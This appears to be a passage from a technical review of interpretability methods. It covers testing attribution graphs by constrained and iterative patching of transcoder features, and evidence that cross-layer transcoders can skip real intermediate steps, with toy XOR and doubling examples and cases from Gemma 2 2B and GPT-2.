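Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses, because the local replacement model may reach the original model's outputs by different steps. They test these hypotheses by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. If a Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature, for example, weakening the first should weaken the second.

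To change a feature in a per-layer transcoder, a researcher can simply subtract its one decoder vector and let the rest of the network run. An edge from a cross-layer feature adds up the feature's writes to several layers, so subtracting one vector tests only part of the edge. Subtracting all the vectors creates a different problem.

### Counting an effect twice

In the doubling example, one cross-layer feature replaces three MLPs and makes their writes of 1, 2 and 4. According to the graph, removing this feature should reduce the direction's final size from 8 to 1.

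Suppose a researcher subtracts the feature's decoder vectors one by one while the original network runs:

| MLP | Size it reads | MLP adds | Researcher subtracts | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The direction ends at −4 instead of 1. After the first subtraction, the second MLP already adds 1 instead of 2, so subtracting the full 2 removes part of the feature's effect twice. The error compounds with depth. After ten doublings, the procedure removes 5,120, although the feature's writes total only 1,023.

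Subtracting at every layer is sometimes right. If each MLP computes its amount from the input token, independently of the other MLPs, the later ones don't respond to the first subtraction, and the direction ends at 1 as it should. But a researcher usually doesn't know in advance how the layers depend on each other.

### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with a method they call constrained patching:

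1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses its sign.
3. Compute an altered MLP output for each layer in the range, using the recorded values.
4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped, or fixed, to these altered values.
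5. Let the MLPs after the range run normally, then compare later features and the output with the first run.

For a single feature, step 3 amounts to

$$\tilde{y}^l = y^l + (M - 1)\,a\,d^l$$

where $y^l$ is the recorded MLP output, $a$ is the feature's recorded activation and $d^l$ is its decoder vector for layer $l$. To change a supernode, one adds a term for each of its features.

Clamping prevents double counting because the MLPs in the range can't respond to the change. The table shows where the direction ends in the doubling example when $M = 0$, for two ways the original network might work.

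| Layers in the range | Each MLP doubles what it reads | Each MLP computes its amount separately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| First | 4 | 7 |
| First and second | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

When the range covers all three layers, the result is 1 in both cases. This matches the graph but doesn't show how the network produced the three writes. The shorter ranges distinguish the two mechanisms because they leave at least one MLP free to respond.

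### Iterative patching

Clamping also blocks some effects a researcher might want to see. Suppose the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change affects another feature that reads at layer 3. That second feature should write something different to layers 4 and 5, but clamping has fixed the MLP outputs there.

Iterative patching includes these effects by recomputing the features layer by layer through the range. At each layer, it computes the features from the altered residual stream and uses their new activations to compute the next MLP outputs. Features that were inactive on the original prompt can become active. After the end of the range, the original model continues from the resulting residual stream.

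The drawback of iterative patching is that effects within the range come from the transcoder rather than the original MLPs. Repeatedly encoding and decoding the stream can also accumulate error. If each recomputed layer passed on only 90% of a change, 73% would remain after three layers. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because it makes a more precise change. The *circuit-tracer* library from Hanna and colleagues offers both methods but uses iterative patching by default, so researchers who report steering the same feature may have run quite different experiments.

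### Where the range should end

If the range of layers ends too early, it leaves out some of the feature's own writes. If it ends too late, it fixes the outputs of MLPs that should respond to the change. A range that covers every layer fixes every MLP output, so it doesn't test how the model responds.

The graph can help with this choice. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features at layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extended further. They tested this by starting the range at layer 1 and varying its last layer.

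For each diagram of a supernode intervention, they ended the intervention at the layer that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but each diagram therefore shows the largest of several results. They acknowledge that this choice makes the validation coarse.

Hanna and colleagues chose their range differently in an experiment on Gemma 2 2B. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the CLT graph included Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied these features' activations by −4 and set California features, found on a similar prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original values. They used constrained patching over layers 16–21, late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%.

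### Which results are nearly guaranteed

This kind of test will almost certainly confirm a direct edge because, with attention weights held constant, the intervention sends a change through the same fixed linear maps that give the edge its weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the test is guaranteed to confirm the edge if the range ends at the target's layer.

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. Suppressing A will suppress B almost automatically, so the experiment is informative only if it shows whether C and the word's probability also change as predicted.

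This matters more for CLTs because their direct edges can span many layers. For the edge from Copenhagen at layer 1 to Denmark at layer 8, an intervention over layers 1 to 8 supplies all the intermediate writes, so it would confirm the edge even if the original network needed several steps to produce them. If the range ends earlier, the result also depends on how the remaining intermediate MLPs respond, so it can differ from what the graph predicts.

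Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) found that the method's errors came mainly from how later parts of the network responded to the change, not from nonlinearity in the changed component itself.

An addition experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is a more demanding test. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, features further along the last-digit path weakened, while the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment is evidence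 that the two paths are separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answer.

These tests also can't detect effects that depend on a change in attention, because Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, they found features that seem to mark the correct option. Activating these features on option C made the model answer "C". With attention frozen, the model's answer didn't change, so the standard test would have missed this mechanism.

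### How strongly to change a feature

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse features instead, with a factor of −1, and sometimes use a larger negative factor. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" supernode had only a minor effect on the output, but a factor of −5 had a visible effect. The "say _A" supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and it also affects the output indirectly.

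Strong interventions may be necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. If the chosen features carry 60% of a signal, setting them to zero leaves 40% of it. Reversing their sign changes the total to −20% of the original, which is more likely to affect the output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that layers partly correct what the preceding layer wrote, and argues that this helps explain why weak interventions fail.

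A strong intervention can make a path look more important than it normally is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that Gemma's graph for the Dallas question also has shortcuts from "Dallas" straight to "Austin". Factors of −4 and 10 could overwhelm those shortcuts, so the experiment shows that the state features can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on them.

A strong intervention might also disrupt the output no matter which features a researcher chose. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) controls for this with random sets of features from outside the labeled supernodes, matched to the real intervention in the number of features at each layer. An effect that appears only with the labeled features is much better evidence than a large effect alone.

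### Tests over many features

Individual examples could be unusually favorable, so Ameisen and colleagues also used constrained patching to remove every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This supports using indirect paths to decide which features matter.

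The next experiment measured how removing one feature affected the activations of later ones. For a feature at layer $i$, the removal was always applied over layers $i$ to $i+2$. Influence in the graph and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72, averaged over the prompts. Few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

That is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other, but the figure probably overstates their accuracy somewhat. For targets up to three layers after the source, the range includes every write that contributes to the direct edge, so part of the agreement is nearly guaranteed. The correlation also doesn't account for the sign of an effect, and it compares only the order of the effects, not their sizes. Repeating the calculation on only the more distant pairs would be a harder test.

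In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original model. They made the same change at one token position in both models and measured how activations changed at each later layer. They tested three kinds of change: changing an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random direction. They kept the original model's attention weights fixed, as they are in the replacement model.

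One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so at this layer the responses seem to differ mainly in direction, not size.

The differences grew over later layers. Agreement in direction declined gradually, while errors in size could become enormous, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains much of the error in size. After a change, the original model recalculates how much to rescale the stream, which can limit a growing response, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the recorded values.

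These results are less encouraging than the individual case studies, but the two are compatible. The case studies usually change whole groups of features, look for effects in the expected direction and use the most effective range of layers. A graph can pass such tests and still poorly predict what a single feature will do many layers later.

Other replacements for the MLPs may do better. MOLTs, for example, replace an MLP with a set of linear maps that are each active only on some tokens. According to another note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they are more faithful to the original mechanism than transcoders and need less compute.

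On the 18-layer model, CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the response about equally well. After changes to features at layer 5, per-layer transcoders had a lower normalized error one layer later, but over the following layers, errors built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders than in the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT's errors may build up more slowly because its paths are shorter.

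This comparison gives no reason to think that CLTs are less faithful in general. But it averages over many changes, so a CLT could match per-layer transcoders overall and still be wrong about a particular circuit where it skips a step.

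## When a direct connection skips a real step

Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in a later layer. A CLT feature that detects A has decoders for both layers, so it can write B and C by itself. The attribution graph then shows A leading to B and A leading to C, with no connection from B to C. The CLT's outputs are all correct, but someone reading the graph would conclude that the model doesn't need B to compute C.

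Ameisen and colleagues warned in March 2025 that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates, and gave the Copenhagen and Denmark features as a possible example. They added that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and could fail on unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues went further in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that the usual training objective rewards CLTs for skipping steps.

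### Why training might favor the shortcut

A wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function. The first-layer features of a CLT form such a network, with outputs at every MLP in the model. In principle, they could predict a late MLP's output directly from the input, at least where attention adds no new information.

A CLT can hold many rarely used features without raising its sparsity penalty, because the penalty applies only to active features. It can therefore supply the many extra units that a shallow network usually needs to do the same job as a deep one. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, which uses the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. The penalties that McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma 3 and Zhuo and colleagues used for their JumpReLU baseline count only active features, so extra writes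 add nothing to them.

A separate feature for the intermediate step adds to the number of active features whenever it activates. If a shortcut reconstructs the MLP outputs equally well with fewer active features, it scores better on the training objective.

### Shared work or a second step

If several layers each contribute part of the same feature, one cross-layer feature describes their contributions well. Lange and colleagues object to merging features across layers only when a later layer turns an intermediate result into something else.

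One suggested way to tell these cases apart is to compare the directions the two layers write in. If they are nearly perpendicular, the earlier layer is computing something different from the later one, and the model probably uses two steps.

The other is to break the connection between the layers. One could run the later MLP on a copy of the residual stream without the earlier layer's write, while leaving that write in the stream for everything else. Removing a neuron isn't enough, because that also removes the neuron's direct contribution to the output. The behavior should survive if the layers contribute separately and fail if the later layer needs the intermediate result.

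Amplification shows why both tests are useful. In the doubling example, suppose the second and third MLPs don't receive what earlier MLPs wrote. Each then reads a size of 1 and adds 1, so the direction ends at size 4 instead of 8. The later layers therefore depend on the earlier ones, but all the layers write the same direction, and few people would want a separate feature for each doubling.

### A network with a known intermediate step

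To show that a CLT can skip a real step, Lange and colleagues built a small network by hand, so that they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is either true (+1) or false (−1), and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1) \end{aligned}$$

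If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, $e$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Otherwise it is 0. The other three work the same way, so one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 when the first XOR is true, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 when the second is true. The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

There are only 16 possible inputs:

| XORs that are true | Number of inputs | $e+f+g+h$ | $i$ |
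|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so it's easy to see what a transcoder reads and writes. Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both reconstructed the two MLP outputs perfectly.

The per-layer transcoders kept the intermediate step. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only on the four inputs where both XORs are true. In the CLT, no second-layer features activated on any input, and eight first-layer features did all the computation. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote to $i$ through their second decoder. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled unwanted writes.

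The connection test shows that the second MLP needs $e$ to $h$. Without them, it computes $\text{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$ on every input, and the network can never output "true". According to the CLT's graph, this failure wouldn't happen, because none of the graph's paths to $i$ pass through the intermediate values.

### Is sparsity really the cause?

The toy network is small enough that we can work out how few active features each solution needs. A first-layer feature can pick out any single input. For instance, $a - b + c - d$ equals 4 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and is at most 2 on the other 15 inputs. A CLT could therefore use 12 features as a lookup table, one for each input where the network writes anything. The table gives the average number of active features over the 16 inputs.

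| Solution | First layer | Second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for each original neuron | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table, plus a second-layer feature for $i$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Lookup table that also writes $i$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Trained CLT | about 2 | 0 | about 2 |

The sparsest solution does skip the second step, which supports the argument about incentives. But the trained CLT used more active features than a faithful copy of the network would need, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why it skips the step. Perhaps the first-layer features learned to predict both outputs early in training, leaving the second-layer features with no error to correct. The experiment shows that a CLT can skip a step even when a faithful solution would be sparser than the one it learned, which is arguably a more serious problem than the one the original argument described.

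The skipped step matters because a transcoder is meant to explain how this particular network computes the function, even though a network with one hidden layer could also compute it. The difference can also affect predictions on other inputs. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e = 2$ and the network gives $i = 1$, even though the second XOR is false. A second-layer feature that reads $e + f + g + h$ would predict this output correctly. A strict lookup table would give 0, because no feature for a true expression would fully match. Lange and colleagues trained and tested on the same 16 inputs, so their results don't show how the trained CLT would behave on this input.

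Correct predictions on new inputs wouldn't prove that the steps are right either. Two networks can both multiply any pair of numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication.

A stronger reply is that lookup tables become impractical as the number of inputs grows. With two XORs, the table needs 12 features and a copy of the neurons needs 5. With ten, the table needs $4^{10} - 2^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, while a copy needs 21. Lange and colleagues accept that larger problems may force a CLT to keep intermediate steps. In language, though, only some combinations are common, and a CLT could learn shortcuts for those while keeping the intermediate steps for the rest.

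The toy network also has no attention. A CLT feature reads one token position at one layer, so it can't use information that an attention head brings in later. Real language models move information this way all the time, which should prevent some shortcuts.

### Early layers in GPT-2 and Gemma

If the argument also applies to language models, CLTs should rely heavily on early features, since those can write to the most layers. To check this, Lange and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, both on 100 million tokens. Each had about 10,000 features per layer, with 12 to 15 active on average. They trained the per-layer transcoders together, so joint training alone couldn't explain a difference.

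The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders showed no such imbalance. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer design, not from GPT-2's activations.

However, legitimate merging produces the same imbalance. In the doubling example, the per-layer version has one active feature at each of three layers, while the cross-layer version has one at the first layer and none after it, even though no distinct step has disappeared. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that cross-layer features do a lot of merging, but not how much of it is wrong.

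For Gemma 2 2B, Lange and colleagues measured how much of the contribution to the most likely next token comes from early features. They added up the positive edges from features in the first $n$ layers and divided by the total for all layers:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l \leq n} \sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}{\sum_{l} \sum_{k \in E_l} w_k}$$

Here $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from features at layer $l$, and $w_k$ is the weight of edge $k$. The prompts were a mix of memorized passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. (The write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in the corresponding figure's caption.) With per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly linearly with depth. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers.

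This measure has a similar problem, because it credits a feature's whole edge to the layer where the feature reads, even the parts written much later. For the reader at the end of the doubling example, the first layer gets 1/7 of the credit with per-layer features and all of it with a cross-layer feature. Splitting each edge by the layer where each write happens would make the comparison fairer. The two transcoders also came from different groups, so their training differed in other ways.

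Even so, merging alone putting nearly everything in the first two layers would be surprising, because it would mean the other 24 layers of MLPs compute almost nothing new. Another possible explanation is that some early features are active on every token and supply the MLPs' average outputs. Their contribution would look large without replacing any step specific to the prompt.

Other CLTs don't show such an extreme pattern. In the Qwen3-8B-Base CLTs from Zhuo and colleagues, most active features were in middle layers, although early layers had more than their difficulty would suggest. This was true even of the JumpReLU version, which doesn't penalize extra writes. In image models, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that reconstructions drew most on nearby layers, though their CLTs had many more active features. Neither result rules out skipped steps, because a layer can have many active features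 and still lack the one that matters for a given prompt.

There is also direct evidence that CLTs can keep intermediate steps. In the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B, the CLT graph included Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" as well as the shortcuts, so the CLT does not always turn reasoning into a lookup.

### Two accounts of the MIT license

Lange and colleagues give one detailed case from a real model. The MIT license, a short legal text that accompanies a great deal of software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability of nearly 100%. The two kinds of transcoder give different explanations for this:

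| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Important late features | One group promotes forms of "sell", another promotes present-tense verbs | One promotes forms of "sell", another marks the commas in this list |
| Main inputs to them | The listed verbs, the "and/or" construction, the software-license context and some tokens specific to this license | Features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are always active |
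| Apparent mechanism | General grammar, with a memorized correction | A memorized lookup |

The disagreement would matter for predicting how the model handles text it hasn't memorized. Lange and colleagues favor the per-layer account, mainly because the present-tense features also activate on other text. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features activated in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without.

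They then steered the features with a strength of −0.7, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up license, the same change shifted predictions toward words like "publishing" and "printing". They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph for the license. The features are also active on text other than the memorized license. If they weren't, a CLT might reasonably merge them into a license feature.

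This is fairly good evidence that Gemma has some general representation of present-tense verbs, but weaker evidence that the CLT skipped a step. The steered features are in the 23rd and 26th of the model's 26 layers. A feature in the last layer has no later MLP to influence, so steering it mostly shows which words its decoder promotes. The experiment doesn't show what normally activates the features or how much the prediction depends on them.

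The CLT might also split the same concept across several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a CLT feature that was active on all of them. There was none, and features seemed to become more specific as CLTs grew. A search for one general present-tense feature could fail for the same reason, even if several narrower features together represent the present tense.

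Finally, this is a single prompt, and it may be unusual. Lange and colleagues say their CLTs do badly on memorized sequences for reasons they can't yet explain. The CLT's account of the license may be wrong because of that problem rather than a general tendency to skip steps. They acknowledge that without a known circuit to compare against, the CLT could be right, and the per-layer transcoders could be showing steps that Gemma doesn't take.

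### Can per-layer transcoders invent steps?

Suppose three MLPs each compute the same direction separately from the input token. In principle, a per-layer transcoder feature at the second layer could activate on what the first MLP wrote, because that perfectly predicts the second MLP's output. The graph would then show a chain, even though the three computations are independent.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrated a different failure in a single-layer transcoder. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately:

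$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

With random training data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these units. Olah then changed the data so that 5% of it was copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature that detected this point and wrote the whole answer. The features for the three separate positions shifted so that they no longer activated on this point.

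The network processes the repeated point like any other, but the transcoder memorized it because one active feature could replace three. The strength of this effect depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the pressure toward sparsity.

The MIT license appears word for word many times in training data, so training rewards both kinds of transcoder for memorizing it. This makes the CLT's lookup account more suspect and casts some doubt on the memorized correction in the per-layer account. There is less reason to doubt the general present-tense features, because the error Olah found was spurious memorization rather than spurious grammar.

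Olah argues that having to match the model after every step limits how far transcoders can diverge from it. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that must agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. This limit is weaker for a CLT. It has to match every MLP's output, but a feature computed in the first layer can supply part of its output at the twentieth, so the CLT can use just one nonlinearity where the model takes several steps.

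Lookup tables are a wider problem for transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite other research suggesting that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features for particular combinations of inputs. The graphs can match the model's answers without showing the structure that connects one sum to another.

### Changing the sparsity penalty

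Lange and colleagues think the most promising near-term experiment is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. In Hansen's trial on Qwen3, described earlier, this made little difference to the spread of active features, perhaps because the sum stayed inside the tanh. Hansen didn't test whether the resulting circuits were more faithful, so the trial shows only that this change doesn't remove the imbalance.

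A separate tanh for each decoder vector would make the extra write count as much as an extra feature. In the XOR network, the lookup table that writes $i$ would then have an average penalty of $1.00\lambda$ instead of $0.75\lambda$. The version with a second-layer feature also has a penalty of $1.00\lambda$, so the penalty would no longer favor skipping the step, but it wouldn't favor keeping it either. Neither form of the tanh penalty applies to TopK CLTs, or to CLTs whose penalty counts active features without using decoder length.

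Another proposal is to penalize large differences in L0 between layers. This doesn't address the cause of those differences, and it could push a CLT to activate useless features at layers that really do very little. It would also penalize legitimate merging.

### Limiting reach, and other remedies

Limiting each feature to the next few layers would make the longest shortcuts impossible. If features could write only to their own layer and the next five, first-layer features couldn't help reconstruct an MLP near the end of Gemma, and the CLT would need later features there. Those later features could still read what early features wrote, since it stays in the residual stream. Lange and colleagues describe the limit as a practical fix for the worst cases. It wouldn't fix the XOR network, where the skipped step is in the next layer, because any limit that allows cross-layer features at all would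 allow that shortcut.

Training could also reward features for correlating with the neurons at each layer, as Lange and colleagues suggest, so that they match the model's internal activity more closely. In the XOR network, this would favor a second-layer feature that tracks the neuron for $i$. In a real model, it might just make features resemble individual neurons, which is desirable only if neurons are good units of analysis.

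Olah's proposal is to match how each MLP responds to small changes in its input:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Each $J$ is a matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Computing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, so Olah compares their effects on random vectors, which gives the same result on average up to a constant factor. In the absolute-value example, the penalty removed the memorization feature, though some other features remained slightly distorted.

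For a CLT, such a penalty would directly detect the skipped step in the XOR network. When both XORs are true, a small increase in $e$ raises $i$ by the same amount in the original network. In the CLT, no second-layer feature is active, so the derivative of $i$ with respect to $e$ is zero.

The same penalty would also discourage merging in the doubling example. The original second MLP responds to the size of the direction it reads, but what a single cross-layer feature writes at that layer is already fixed. Matching derivatives would therefore push a CLT back toward one feature per layer, except where later MLPs don't depend on earlier ones. Lange and colleagues suspect that faithfulness and efficient merging may fundamentally conflict in the current design, and this example supports that. Olah tested only single-layer transcoders and warns that an exact match may be undesirable because superposition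 can blur the derivatives.

How training starts could also matter. McDougall and colleagues used matching to exclude duplicate features, but this method can't distinguish a copy of an earlier feature from a later feature that uses the earlier one's output for a new step. In the XOR network, the feature for $i$ reads exactly what the feature for $e$ writes, so the method could discard the feature for $i$ as a copy. Further training might restore such features, but this would be worth checking.

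No one seems to have published a test of whether any of these proposals reduces skipped steps in a real model's CLT. The ICML abstract still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

### Checking a particular graph

For now, researchers can look for skipped steps in the circuits they care about. One warning sign is a layer where the CLT has no relevant active features but removing the model's neurons changes the answer. Comparing the CLT's graph with one from per-layer transcoders can also help. Lange and colleagues began their study after finding that seemingly solid results from per-layer transcoders often didn't appear with CLTs. A disagreement between the graphs identifies a step worth testing, though it doesn't show which graph is wrong.

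Tracing the circuit in the model's own neurons avoids relying on either kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's CLT case studies this way and got similar results. This supports the CLT's account of that circuit, but it is little evidence of how often CLTs skip steps in others.

Another check is to vary the CLT's training data. Barez and colleagues list sensitivity to training data as an open question in their November 2026 survey. For the MIT license, one could train a second CLT on text with most of the repeated copies removed. The language model would be unchanged, so if the same lookup features appeared again, that would be good evidence that the model memorizes the license. If they disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the new CLT might have seen too few examples to learn a mechanism the model uses.
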